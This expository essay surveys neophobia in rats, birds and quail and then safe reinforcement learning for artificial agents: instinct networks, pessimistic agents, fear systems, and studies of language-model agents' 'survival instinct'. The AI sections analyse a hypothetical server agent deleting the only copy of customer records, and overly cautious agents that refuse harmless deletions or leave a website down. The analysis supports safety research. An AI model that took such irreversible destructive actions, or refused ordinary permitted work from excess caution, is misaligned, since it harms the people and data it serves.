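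The trap caught all six Wistar rats within seven minutes. It caught one wild-type rat within an hour and a second within four days, and the other four were still free when the test ended after a week. The wild-type rats explored the trap from the outside first, sometimes setting it off without going in. When they looked inside, most kept low and stretched out so they could retreat at once. The samples were tiny, but the difference was very large, and it is probably hereditary because both groups grew up in captivity. Laboratory rats have lived for many generations in places where walking into a strange metal box is harmless.

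The difference is much less clear for food. According to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*, laboratory rats are less neophobic in general, but a more recent experiment did not replicate early claims that they are less wary of new foods. When their usual food changed, wild-type and laboratory rats temporarily ate less, by a similar amount, though the wild-type rats showed more signs of stress.

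Wild rats also differ in how wary they are of new objects. In an earlier test, wild rats from a park in central Tokyo avoided new objects. Koizumi, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2021), in *Existence of wild brown rats (Rattus norvegicus) that are indifferent to novel objects*, repeated the test with wild rats from a wholesale market and found that new objects did not change their behaviour. Koizumi and colleagues suspect a genetic difference, because rats in different parts of a city form distinct populations. But objects come and go all day in a market, and rats trapped there as adults would have had time to get used to that.

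The farm rats that Modlinska and Stryjek filmed had grown up in similar conditions. The farmer regularly moved hay, furniture and equipment, the food in the barn kept changing, and nobody had poisoned the rats for four years. In the first experiment, the researchers offered three pellets of familiar feed each evening and sometimes coated one in a spice, such as cinnamon or nutmeg. On the first evening with each of the five spices, the rats took the spiced pellet last or left it. In a second experiment with five other spices, they hesitated longer than usual on the first day, but the delay had gone by the third day.

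Modlinska and Stryjek conclude that rats in a very changeable environment do not show food neophobia. But the rats' first-day delay is neophobia by the ordinary definition, so "mild and brief neophobia" would be more accurate. Their measure was also indirect, because the rats carried every pellet away before eating and the cameras recorded only when they took the food, not how cautiously they ate it.

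Poisoning by humans may explain part of the variation. Poisoned bait kills rats that readily eat unfamiliar food and spares the hesitant ones. Consistent with this, earlier researchers saw no neophobic reaction in rats on an island that had been free of human influence for over a century, although they measured only how much bait disappeared. Upbringing also matters. *Variability of enriched environment does not enhance the enrichment effect on food neophobia in rats* (Modlinska, Chrzanowska and Pisula, 2020) found that rats kept in more stimulating cages were less wary of new food. Rearranging the cages every day had no additional effect, so variety over time may not be what makes rats bolder.

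### A test of 136 bird species

To learn which ways of life favour wariness, researchers need to test many species with the same method; two or three kinds of rat are too few. The ManyBirds Project, a collaboration of 129 people at 77 institutions, did this in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, which tested 1,439 birds of 136 species, from waxbills to cassowaries.

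Each bird received its usual food in its usual bowl twice, once with the bowl alone and once with a strange object 10 to 20 centimetres from it, normally on different days. The objects had blue, yellow, green and red parts, some of them shiny, and were a third to half the bird's size. They had no parts that looked like eyes, because the birds might have taken those for a predator's. The main score was the extra time a bird took to touch its food when the object was there.

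Where possible, the researchers repeated the tests about two weeks apart, up to three times, and used the results to calculate repeatability, the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from consistent differences between individuals. Repeatability would be 1 if every bird took exactly as long each time, and 0 if a bird's first result didn't help predict its second. The time birds took to touch food beside an object had a repeatability of 0.52. Species also differed consistently, with a value of 0.50.

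Some of that consistency has little to do with fear, because some birds are slow to feed anyway. After the researchers adjusted for diet, habitat and similar traits, repeatability was 0.61 for the raw time but only 0.27 for the extra delay. The results also cover only a few weeks, so they do not show that a wary bird stays wary for life.

Diet and migration had the clearest effects on the extra delay:

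| Trait of the species | Estimated change in extra delay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional type of food in its diet | 62 seconds shorter | 13 to 109 seconds shorter |
| Non-migratory, compared with migratory | 136 seconds shorter | 6 to 275 seconds shorter |
| Nomadic, compared with migratory | 164 seconds shorter | 539 shorter to 226 longer |
| Thrives in human-altered habitats | 97 seconds longer | 12 shorter to 211 longer |

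Nearly all the species ate between one and five types of food. If the effect is the same at each step, a bird that eats one type would hesitate about four minutes longer than a bird that eats five. The estimated effect of migration is larger than that of one additional food type, but it is less certain because its uncertainty interval almost reaches zero. Only five species were nomadic, wandering after food without fixed routes, which is too few to draw a conclusion about them. Body size made no detectable difference.

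### Why generalists might be less wary

Species with broad diets were less wary, which seems odd at first because they meet more unknown foods, and so more unknown poisons. The ManyBirds researchers tested two ideas based on the work of the ornithologist Russell Greenberg, and each deals with this differently.

According to the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis, wariness is a cause of narrow diets. A bird that avoids anything strange rarely discovers a new food, so its species remains specialised, while a bolder species keeps adding foods and becomes a generalist. The ManyBirds results fit this hypothesis, but they come from comparing living species, which cannot show whether wariness or specialisation came first. They also fit the reverse order, in which a species first specialises and then becomes wary because it meets so little variety.

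According to the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, animals with more dangerous ways of life are warier. A migrating bird stops in many places, each too briefly to learn what is harmful there, while a resident has all year to learn about one area. Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013), in *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic than Closely Related Resident Icterids*, add that a resident also loses more by holding back, because it has only that one area to feed in. They cite earlier work in which a migratory warbler species was much warier of a new object than its resident relative. Both species were hand-reared, so the difference is probably at least partly inherited.

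If unfamiliar foods are a serious danger, the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about diet. Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite of the ManyBirds result on diet when they studied eight wild populations of six blackbird species at feeding plots in California and Mississippi. Each experiment had an hour of normal feeding, an hour with bright objects around the plot, and another normal hour. Migrants were warier than residents, as in ManyBirds, but fewer birds of the species with broad diets came back to feed when the objects were present.

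ManyBirds is stronger evidence on diet because it covered many more species. In the blackbird study, the rusty blackbird had the broadest diet and was also one of only two fully migratory populations, so the effects of diet and migration are hard to separate. A limitation of ManyBirds is that about 90 percent of its subjects were captive, whereas the blackbirds were wild.

Both studies measured how much a strange object put birds off familiar food, so neither shows how wary generalists are of unfamiliar food. Wild-type rats were far more cautious than laboratory rats about a trap but reacted to new food much as laboratory rats did. ManyBirds would have recorded a generalist bird as bold even if it tastes new foods very cautiously.

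### Bitter taste as an inherited alarm

Once an animal has food in its mouth, taste can provide a second warning. Rejection of bitter substances appears to be extremely old. PsychTable's *Bitter Taste Aversion*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, reproduces a summary of a 1975 work by Garcia and Hankins, who point out that oysters, sea anemones and even some single-celled organisms avoid quinine. Many plant poisons taste bitter to humans, so biologists long assumed that bitterness was a reliable sign of poison.

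Bitterness is a poor sign of toxicity. *The taste of toxicity* (2017) compared databases of bitter and toxic molecules, filling gaps with a program that predicts taste from chemical structure. About 60 percent of the bitter compounds had documented toxicity, although most were not very toxic. Only 56 percent of the toxic compounds were bitter or predicted to be. A separate prediction program, described in *BitterSweet*, classed 55 percent of about 580,000 toxic compounds as bitter and another 26 percent as sweet.

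Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common bitterness is among all substances. *Bitter or not?*, which introduced the program used in the first comparison, predicts that about 44 percent of a broad sample of molecules are bitter. Suppose that 10 percent of the unfamiliar substances an animal meets are toxic. If 56 percent of toxic substances are bitter and 44 percent of all substances are, a bitter taste raises the chance of toxicity from 10 percent to about 13 percent, and the absence of bitterness lowers it to about 8 percent. An animal that rejected everything bitter and ate everything else would therefore reject much harmless food and still swallow many poisons.

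The true value of the signal could be higher or lower, because a chemical database doesn't represent what an animal would find in a meadow, and the calculation ignores how much of each compound a plant contains. Alkaloids, which include many plant poisons, are more common among the toxic compounds than among the bitter ones. But in a commercial collection of natural products, *Bitter or not?* predicts that 77 percent are bitter, a higher share than among the toxic compounds, so bitterness would not be a useful warning in surroundings like that.

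In a 1994 paper also summarised by PsychTable, John Glendinning reached a similar conclusion from animals' behaviour. He found no tendency for mammals to detect and reject highly toxic compounds at lower concentrations than harmless ones, which would be expected if the response tracked danger. He proposed that the right sensitivity depends on how much of an animal's usual food is bitter. A carnivore seldom meets bitter food, so it can refuse all of it and lose almost nothing, but a browser, which eats the leaves of shrubs and trees, would have little left to eat if it did the same.

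Across 30 mammal species, sensitivity to quinine, a bitter compound, was highest in carnivores, followed by omnivores, grazers (which eat grass) and browsers (which eat leaves from shrubs and trees). Glendinning called the pattern suggestive. Browsers also produce large amounts of a salivary protein that binds tannins, the compounds that make many leaves bitter and astringent, while grazers produce none. Species that tolerated bitterness were generally better at tolerating poisons too. That tolerance also protects them from poisons that don't taste bitter.

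Di Pizio and Niv report in *Promiscuity and selectivity of bitter molecules and their receptors* that the number of bitter receptor types varies just as much, from 3 in chickens to 50 in frogs. *The taste of toxicity* found no link between how poisonous a compound is and how many receptor types it activates.

### Breeding quail for quick or slow acceptance

Natural selection can adjust wariness only if some of the differences between individuals are heritable. Marples and Brakefield (1995), in *Genetic variation for the rate of recruitment of novel insect prey*, tested this in Japanese quail. Their main test food was the two-spot ladybird, which is harmless to quail although its red and black pattern warns of a bad taste. Nearly all the birds ended up eating two-spots, but some accepted them almost immediately while others needed more than ten encounters.

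The researchers started with 50 birds and mated the quickest males with the quickest females and the slowest with the slowest, then repeated this in the next generation. In each five-minute trial, a bird received three ladybirds, along with two mealworms to draw it to the dish. Over the first two generations of offspring, birds from the quick line first tasted a ladybird after an average of 9.6 minutes of exposure, and birds from the slow line after 12.4 minutes.

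Breeding had changed how readily the quail first tried the insect, but not how long they took to go from the first taste to regular eating. Marples and Brakefield also put each quail in an unfamiliar cage with mealworms at the far end of a passage between bright yellow boards, and the two lines were equally slow to reach the food. So in quail, too, wariness of new prey is partly separate from wariness of new surroundings.

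Quick acceptance was riskier when the prey was dangerous. In the third generation, the researchers offered six birds from each line three toxic seven-spot ladybirds a day for five days. The quick birds ate 19 of their 90 ladybirds, and the slow birds ate one. This is limited evidence because each group of six came from a single pair of parents and one quick bird ate eight of the 19. But in the larger second generation, quick birds also took longer to learn to stop eating seven-spots.

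Marples and Brakefield also noticed that many researchers train birds to eat a test prey and drop those that refuse. That leaves only the adventurous birds, so the published results may understate how wary the species is.

Selection can also change what an animal is ready to learn. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) kept populations of fruit flies in which either a colour or an odour reliably accompanied quinine. After 40 generations, flies from the populations with the reliable odour learned more readily from odour and less readily from colour. They had inherited a tendency to treat smells as informative, rather than a fear of any particular smell. This tendency would help them avoid dangers their ancestors never met, provided those dangers could still be detected by smell.

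### Wariness that rises with danger

A fixed level of wariness will be wrong for some individuals, because one stream may be full of predators and the next nearly free of them. In a 2013 paper, Grant Brown and colleagues showed that fish and tadpoles adjust their wariness to the apparent danger. The researchers repeatedly exposed some animals to the scent that injured members of their species release, a sign that a predator is feeding nearby. Afterwards these animals reacted fearfully to unfamiliar smells, although no predator had ever attacked them.

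This could help an animal survive its first meeting with a predator, which it has no other way to prepare for. Dorfman and colleagues describe an experiment in which fish exposed to predator cues early in life in captivity survived better after release into the wild. Wariness of unknown smells also makes statistical sense after signs of one predator, because those signs are evidence that the area is dangerous, and an unknown smell in a dangerous area is more likely to come from a predator.

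Since heredity and experience both change wariness, a difference between two wild populations could come from either. Birds in cities and at the edge of an invasion are generally less neophobic than others of their species. Bolder birds may have done better there, or life there may have been less frightening. Dorfman and colleagues propose raising birds from both populations in the same laboratory. If the difference remained, it would point to heredity. If it disappeared, researchers could expose both groups to something unpleasant and see whether one became warier than the other.

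### What too much wariness costs

The 136 seconds that separated migrants from residents in ManyBirds is about 0.3 percent of a twelve-hour day, so the delay alone does little harm. But a bird that waits may lose the food to another animal, and Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues think this is one reason residents approach changes quickly.

Refusing food harms an animal more than hesitating before eating it. In the first round of ManyBirds, 35 percent of the birds did not touch their familiar food while the object was beside it, in trials that usually lasted at most 20 minutes. Unlike a captive bird, a wild one in winter may not get another meal. An animal that still refuses a new food after its first fear has passed, which biologists call dietary conservatism, can lose that food for good.

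Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that neophobia also slows learning and problem-solving. It may keep a species out of new habitats too, but in ManyBirds, species that thrive in human-altered places were no less wary than those that avoid them. This finding does not support the popular idea that birds do well around people because their species was bold to start with.

Fear can also spread to harmless things. An animal poisoned by one food may avoid others that resemble it, and the worse the experience, the wider the range of things it avoids. Dorfman and colleagues compare the extreme case to post-traumatic stress disorder in humans. Harmless encounters would normally reduce the fear, but an animal that keeps its distance doesn't have those encounters.

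## Giving an artificial agent wariness before it acts

A wild-type rat raised in a laboratory is wary of traps it has never seen. An artificial agent has no ancestors to inherit wariness from, so its designers have to supply any caution it needs before its first mistake. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared how mice and an ordinary learning agent behave in the same danger.

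### Mice and a learning agent in the same maze

In repeated sessions, the researchers put eight thirsty laboratory mice into a hexagonal arena full of obstacles. Each mouse had to reach water without letting a robot catch it. The robot chased any mouse in view and otherwise moved to a random hidden spot. When it came within 27.5 centimetres of a mouse, it fired a blast of air.

Han and colleagues then trained a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated copy of the arena. The agent gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one if the robot caught it. It used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and uses the model to plan a few steps ahead.

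The mice reached the water without being caught in 86 percent of runs, and the agent reached its goal in about 80 percent. About 70 percent of the mice's paths followed the walls, and in about 28 percent of runs the mice barely moved at first. The agent never did either. It took about seven quarter-second steps, half as long as the mice took, and visited 21 percent of the arena, compared with 77 percent for the mice. The places they visited overlapped by only 20.9 percent. Two other common algorithms learned to behave much like this agent. The mice also avoided the robot after a single air blast, while the agents usually needed several.

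Han and colleagues made two changes to the agent. The first multiplied the capture penalty by 200 whenever the agent replayed a capture during training. The agent then took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, but still did not wait.

The second change discouraged the agent from entering situations in which a wrong move would matter. The agent estimates how much reward will follow each action. When the robot is near, these estimates spread out, because one step may lead to safety and another to capture. The researchers subtracted a fraction of the variance of the estimates from the value of each situation. If two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.7, the variance is 0.01, and a fraction of one-tenth gives a deduction of only 0.001. If they are worth 0.9 and −0.9, the variance is 0.81 and the deduction is 0.081.

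With both changes, the agent hesitated at the start of 32 percent of runs and took about 14 steps, and its overlap with the mice rose to 86.1 percent. Overlap measures only whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often or in what way. The agent still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. Training was unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings. Han and colleagues show that the changed agent moved more like a mouse, but they report no success rate for it, so it is unclear whether the robot caught it less often.

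### Did the agent lack fear, or was the penalty too small?

Han and colleagues conclude that standard agents lack an instinct for self-preservation. But their agent lost only one point when it was captured. They chose that figure because an air blast is a fairly mild punishment, and an agent that risks a mild punishment isn't necessarily reckless.

The lack of a prior explains the agents' slow learning well. As Han and colleagues say, evolution has selected mice for avoiding risk over millions of years, while a neural network starts from scratch. But the lack of a prior explains the agent's final route less well, because a prior matters less as evidence accumulates. The agent had met the robot many times by the end of its 100,000 training steps, or about seven hours of arena time.

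The small penalty doesn't fully explain the route either. In the agent's scoring, a reward lost 0.5 percent of its value with each step of delay, so seven extra steps reduced its value by about 3.4 percent. Assuming every run ended in either the goal or capture, a route twice as long would have been worth taking if it raised the success rate from 80 percent to about 81 percent. Multiplying the penalty by 200 should have made waiting worthwhile for even a tiny gain in safety, but the agent still didn't wait. Either waiting didn't help in the simulation, or the agent never learned that it did.

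The mice received the same mild punishment but took it much more seriously. They behaved as if the thing chasing them could kill them, as most things that chased their ancestors could. In this arena it could not, but their caution added only a few seconds to each run.

An animal may be timid because it thinks danger is likely or because it gives more weight to the worst outcomes. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes a model by Shen and Dayan of how mice explore an unfamiliar object. To cover the range from brave to timid mice, the model varied their prior beliefs about the hazard and their sensitivity to risk, measured by conditional value at risk. Designers can adjust an artificial agent's prior beliefs and risk sensitivity in the same way.

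A simulation of evolution suggests that mild harm may not produce fear. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), most prey agents evolved a distinct fear of the predators that hunted them. But when the danger was pitfalls that injured agents without killing them, agents could evolve a liking for the pitfalls, because going near them was a reasonable way to get enough food. Besides being nonlethal, the pitfalls differed from the predators by staying still and never multiplying. The pitfall results exclude two of the seven populations, which went extinct.

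### Language models near a predator and a poison

Han and colleagues also let a language model, GPT-4o, control the simulated mouse. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task. It dodged the robot when the robot was in view, but it entered the arena without any apparent strategy, even while it described its movement as cautious. Han and colleagues suggest that such models may lack something like anxiety and fear.

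The evidence for this is thin. The researchers ran few trials because of the cost. They told the model to make one small move each turn, but didn't mention waiting or say that capture would be fatal. They also gave it a sample answer about keeping away from places where the predator might be, and the model may have copied its cautious remarks from that answer.

The same model, GPT-4o, looked timid in another experiment. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents had to cross a lethal poison zone to fetch treasure. GPT-4o often retreated and completed the task in 33.3 percent of trials, while larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed it every time. GPT-4o's two results could differ because of how the researchers described the danger. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so neither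 experiment is a good guide to current agents.

Even a strong instinct for self-preservation would not protect the server's records, because losing them does the agent no harm.

### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

Mahajan and Seymour follow an earlier survey in dividing safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the agent's goal and methods that change how it explores. The two changes that Han and colleagues made are of the first kind.

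Another way to change the goal is to make the agent plan as if it might choose badly later. An ordinary agent values a situation by the best action available, while a pessimistic one also gives some weight to the worst. Suppose a cliff path leads to a reward of 10, but a wrong step brings a penalty of 100. If the agent puts 10 percent of the weight on the worst action, it values the path at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and avoids it, even though it could walk the path safely. This in turn lowers the value of places that lead to the path. According to Mahajan and Seymour, psychologists have used this model to explain how people with anxiety come to fear situations far from any real threat.

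The simplest way to make an agent wary is to give it low starting estimates of the value of everything it has not tried. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that neophobia can be understood this way. But if a familiar action is worth 1 and every untried action starts at −5, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never try anything new. It needs another mechanism, such as an occasional random choice, to try an action for the first time. A fixed low estimate also doesn't explain why animals approach a strange object, retreat and approach again.

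### An instinct that can override the learner

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave an agent two neural networks. The policy network learns during the agent's life, partly by adding random variation to its actions. The instinct network stays fixed throughout that life. It can weaken the policy network's action and add one of its own. For each direction of movement it produces a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the agent then carries out

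final action = *s* × policy action + (1 − *s*) × instinct action.

If the policy network outputs a step of 0.1 towards a hazard, the instinct network might set *s* to 0.2 and output a step of 0.05 away from it. The combined step is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02, so the agent backs away slightly.

Grbic and Risi produced both networks by simulated evolution. Each generation had 480 agents. Every agent started in the middle of a flat area with four hazard zones and had to learn, from rewards alone, to reach each of four goals it could not see. It lost 10 points for every step inside a hazard zone, including steps taken while learning. The best tenth of the agents became the parents of the next generation. Offspring inherited slightly altered copies of the networks their parents had started with, but nothing their parents had learned.

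Grbic and Risi then tested how safely the evolved agents could learn, and what happened when they removed one part. These are averages over 20 repetitions:

| Agent | Hazard violations while learning | Distance score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy that evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy after removal of its instinct | 8.6 | −8.2 |
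| Random policy with evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Random policy with no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |

In Grbic and Risi's experiments, policies that evolved without an instinct network committed just as few violations as those that evolved with one, but they ended up much farther from their goals on average. The main benefit of the instinct was that it let a safe agent get more done. With a random policy, the instinct prevented a little over half of the violations, so Grbic and Risi claim too much when they write that it alone could steer such a policy away from hazards. The rest of the agent's safety came from a policy that had evolved alongside the instinct.

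### Practising where mistakes are cheap

Evolving the two networks together takes a lot of computing. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, instead trained an instinct on one task and transferred it to others. They first taught an agent to reach targets in a simulation without hazards. Then they added hazards, froze the agent's policy and trained only the instinct network, using the agent's collisions.

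An agent can avoid every hazard by never moving, so this kind of training could easily produce an instinct that blocks every action. To prevent that, Grbic and Risi made the instinct's reward proportional to the agent's progress and to the share of control the instinct left to the policy. An instinct that took complete control received no reward. A collision multiplied that step's reward by −99.

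Untrained policies with the instinct attached then had to learn new tasks among hazards. In a task of pressing the correct buttons, they had a median of 608 collisions per training run of about 64,500 episodes, or fewer than one per hundred episodes. Agents without an instinct collided far more often, even when they had already practised avoiding hazards on the first task. The agent with the instinct scored slightly lower on the button task because it moved more carefully.

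Blocking a dangerous action is not enough when doing nothing is dangerous too. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) used two simulated tasks of this kind, a cart that has to keep a pole balanced and a drone that has to stay in the air. They first trained a safety policy only to keep the machine stable, then a separate policy to reach goals. At each step, the program used the worst 10 percent of predicted outcomes to estimate how long the safety policy would need to restabilize the machine. If that was too long, or if the machine would come too close to failure, the safety policy took over.

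The worst run with the cart had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the worst with the drone had 7 in a million. Some runs had none. An ordinary agent made far more mistakes but reached about 98 percent of the cart's goals, compared with 70 percent for the safer method. At the strictest setting Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried with the cart, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals.

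The results depended heavily on how well the safety policy had practised. The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart that differed only in their random starting points. One allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. In every failure, the safety policy took over too late to recover. In a typical case, the program's separate estimates of the danger disagreed sharply just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had practised little in such situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using that disagreement as a warning in future versions. They have not yet tested the method on a physical drone, where errors in the simulation would also matter.

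### Assuming the worst plausible world

All these methods require the designer to tell the agent, at least during training, when it has done something harmful. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does not need to be told. It considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. To decide, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

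Suppose the server agent would save $1,000 by running the clean-up command. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the unused volumes hold only temporary files, a 7 percent chance that they also hold logs worth $100, and a 3 percent chance that they hold the only copy of the customer records. The first two possibilities cover 97 percent, so an agent with 95 percent pessimism ignores the third. The worst result it considers is a gain of $900, so it runs the command.

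An agent that maximised its expected result would refuse, because a 3 percent chance of losing $1 million far outweighs $1,000. A moderately pessimistic agent can therefore take more risk than one with no pessimism. With 99 percent pessimism, the agent would consider the possible loss of the records and not run the command. To be sure of considering every possibility with a probability above 0.1 percent, it would need 99.9 percent pessimism.

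Cohen and Hutter prove that an agent with enough pessimism will probably never be the first to cause any particular event. Their argument resembles the "Try Everything" lemma, but the imagined second world now contains a disaster in place of a paradise:

1. Take any event that has never happened, such as the loss of the customer records.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the event happens. From then on, every reward is zero.
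3. Until the event happens, both worlds give the agent the same observations, so no evidence can make the second world less probable relative to the real one.
4. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the second world probably always remains among the models it considers.
5. In the worst case, causing the event is therefore worth nothing. The agent does something else, or asks a mentor to choose if every option looks equally bad.

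The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it, but the required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the agent breaks the rule is at most (1 − *β*)/(*cw*), where *β* is the agent's pessimism, *w* is its initial probability for the true world, and *c* is the probability of the disastrous second world as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, keeping the chance below 5 percent requires pessimism above 99.995 percent.

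The rule also applies to harmless events. If nobody has ever restarted the database, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so, even when a restart would fix the website. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true one, and the calculations are feasible only when the set of models is very simple. Engineers would need an approximation, which might not keep these guarantees.

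### Fear that grows with uncertainty

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that is more cautious when it is more uncertain. One part learns the value of each action from both rewards and punishments. A separate fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each place, and it pushes the agent to withdraw. Psychologists call such a response Pavlovian because an animal makes it automatically, whether or not it helps.

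The fear system's share of each decision depends on a running average of the agent's recent surprises, the gaps between what it expected and what it got. In the main simulation, Mahajan and colleagues multiplied this average by 6.5 and capped the result at 1. An average surprise of 0.1 gives the fear system 65 percent of the decision, and 0.02 gives it 13 percent.

The simulated agent had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a reward. When fear had a fixed share of 50 percent, the agent suffered less pain than without fear but took more steps. At 90 percent, it lost track of the reward and did badly on both measures. A version with a flexible share was almost as safe as the 50 percent version and much faster. Its fear settled at 42 percent instead of disappearing, because one move in ten went in the wrong direction and kept surprising the agent.

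Because the fear system records punishment separately, later rewards cannot cancel it out. This protects the agent but can also make it miss a better option. In another maze, the agent could take a reward of 0.1 or cross painful squares, losing at least 0.5, to reach a reward of 1. Without fear, it chose the two about equally often. As the researchers increased the fixed share of fear, the agent learned less about the value of the larger reward.

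Mahajan and colleagues give the agent its withdrawal response in advance, through training that stands in for evolution, but the agent has to suffer pain to learn which places are painful. The system can therefore limit repeated injuries, but it cannot be relied on to prevent a fatal first one.

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the same flexible fear in 28 people. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and had 2.5 seconds to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back. A wrong choice often brought a painful shock. In the first half of the experiment, two of the four kinds of jellyfish gave shocks half the time whatever the person did. In the second half, the correct response avoided a shock 80 percent of the time with every kind.

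Participants received about 89 shocks on average in 240 trials, while random choices would have led to about 120. Direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant sign of the predicted bias. But a mathematical model with flexible fear fit the same data better than one with fixed fear.

This support is modest because uncertainty always fell from the first half to the second, so any bias that wore off with practice might have looked similar. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment needs a version in which uncertainty rises. They also accept that a single system that is more sensitive to punishment could behave like their simulated agents.

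### Paying in deaths or in simulations

Rats evolved to be wary because less wary rats died. A simulated agent can "die" and keep learning, and its designers can replay each death many times. They can also start it in positions that a real machine would rarely survive long enough to reach, as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues did when training their safety policies.

Simulation takes computing time, though. In Grbic and Risi's 2020 experiment, which used a small flat world with four hazards, each agent practised for 2,000 steps on each of four goals, so a generation of 480 agents took 3.84 million steps. A realistic copy of a company's servers would cost far more to run, but still much less than losing real customers' records.

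Natural selection tests animals against every danger in their environment, including dangers nobody has identified. A simulation can't easily match this, even with a large budget, because it contains only what its designers put in. Engineers might let the server agent practise on thousands of copied servers, but if none of them has a crashed database that left its volume unused, the agent will learn that unused volumes are safe to delete. It would then be more confident and more dangerous than an agent with no practice.

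### Too much caution, and dangers that look familiar

Mahajan and Seymour describe a basic trade-off between avoiding harm and learning quickly, and cite theoretical work in which stricter safety limits slow the learning of rewards. At the extreme, the agent does nothing useful, so the server agent would leave the website down and a drone in flight would crash.

Mahajan and Seymour also warn that priors, though useful early on, can generalise too far when circumstances change. An agent that learned in simulation to fear every deletion might refuse to remove temporary files, and the disk would fill up again. They add that few existing methods protect an agent from both outside dangers and faults in its own workings.

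More caution does not help if the agent fails to recognise the danger. Both instinct networks rely on hazards looking the same to the agent's sensors in a new task as they did in training. The fear system of Mahajan and colleagues has least influence where the agent has stopped being surprised, so it offers little protection against a rare danger in a familiar place. The pessimistic agent is better protected in theory, because its rule covers the first loss of the records even if deleting volumes has become routine. But a disaster that takes longer to describe may start with a lower probability in the agent's models, and the agent must then be even more pessimistic to take it into account.

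The server agent could run the clean-up command safely fifty times and delete the crashed database's data on the fifty-first. Neither the command nor the list of unused volumes would look new, so wariness of novelty would not stop the agent. A rule that it must find a second copy of any data before deleting it would prevent the loss.

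## Learning from others before trying

A rat that finds an unfamiliar berry can use other rats' experience instead of relying on its own wariness. When rats from its burrow come home alive after feeding that day, it can smell on their breath what they ate.

### Food on another rat's breath

In the 1970s, the psychologist Bennett Galef began studying how rats share information about food. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes his best-known result. One rat ate cocoa-flavoured chow, then spent time with a young rat away from the food. When the young rat later had to choose between cocoa-flavoured and cinnamon-flavoured chow, it preferred the cocoa.

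To acquire a preference for a new food from another rat, an observer has to smell the food together with carbon disulfide, a compound in rat breath (Noble, Todd and Tuci, 2001, *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*). The combination is good evidence that a living rat has recently eaten the food. Specialised cells in a rodent's nose detect the carbon disulfide. According to *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences*, the same cells detect a substance in urine and droppings, so a rodent can also acquire a preference at a place where others have fed.

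Rats copy each other in other ways too. Pups learn flavours from their mother's milk, and adults follow scent trails to food and prefer food that other rats have scent-marked. Young rats leaving the nest feed where they see adults, but an anaesthetised or dead adult attracts them just as well, so feeding near adults is a poor guide to safety.

In 1983 Galef and two colleagues tested whether rats also learn from each other what not to eat. Observer rats smelled a new food on the breath of a rat that was ill from poison, but came to prefer the food anyway.

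The observers made their mistake even though rats can notice illness in other rats. In a 1980 experiment, rats that drank a flavoured liquid while caged with a poisoned partner later avoided that flavour. So a rat can connect another rat's sickness with what it is drinking itself, but it does not seem to connect the sickness with what the other rat ate.

Allen (1994) recounts a 1950 report by Steiniger, a field observer, who found that poisoned bait stopped working after a time in an area infested with wild rats. The offspring of rats that had survived the poison rejected it without ever touching it. Steiniger thought the adults had marked the bait as dangerous. Galef's work suggests a simpler explanation that requires no warning between rats: the young eat what the adults eat and are wary of everything else.

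### Why a rat can ignore a sick companion

A rat that eats a deadly food usually does not come home, so the smell of a food on a returning rat's breath is good evidence that the food is safe. Suppose that one food in ten is toxic and that a toxic food kills nine out of ten rats that eat it. If 1,000 rats each try an unfamiliar food, 900 eat something harmless. Of the 100 that eat something toxic, 90 die and 10 return sick. So 10 of the 910 returning rats, about 1 percent, smell of a toxic food. An observer that copies a returning rat at random cuts its risk of eating something toxic from 10 percent to about 1 percent, even without checking whether that rat is sick.

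If toxic foods killed only four in ten of the rats that ate them, 60 of the 960 returning rats, or about 6 percent, would smell of a toxic food, so checking whether a returning rat was sick would be more useful. Although unseen deaths mislead a biologist who counts survivors, they help a rat choosing what to eat, because the dead rats don't bring back the smell of toxic food.

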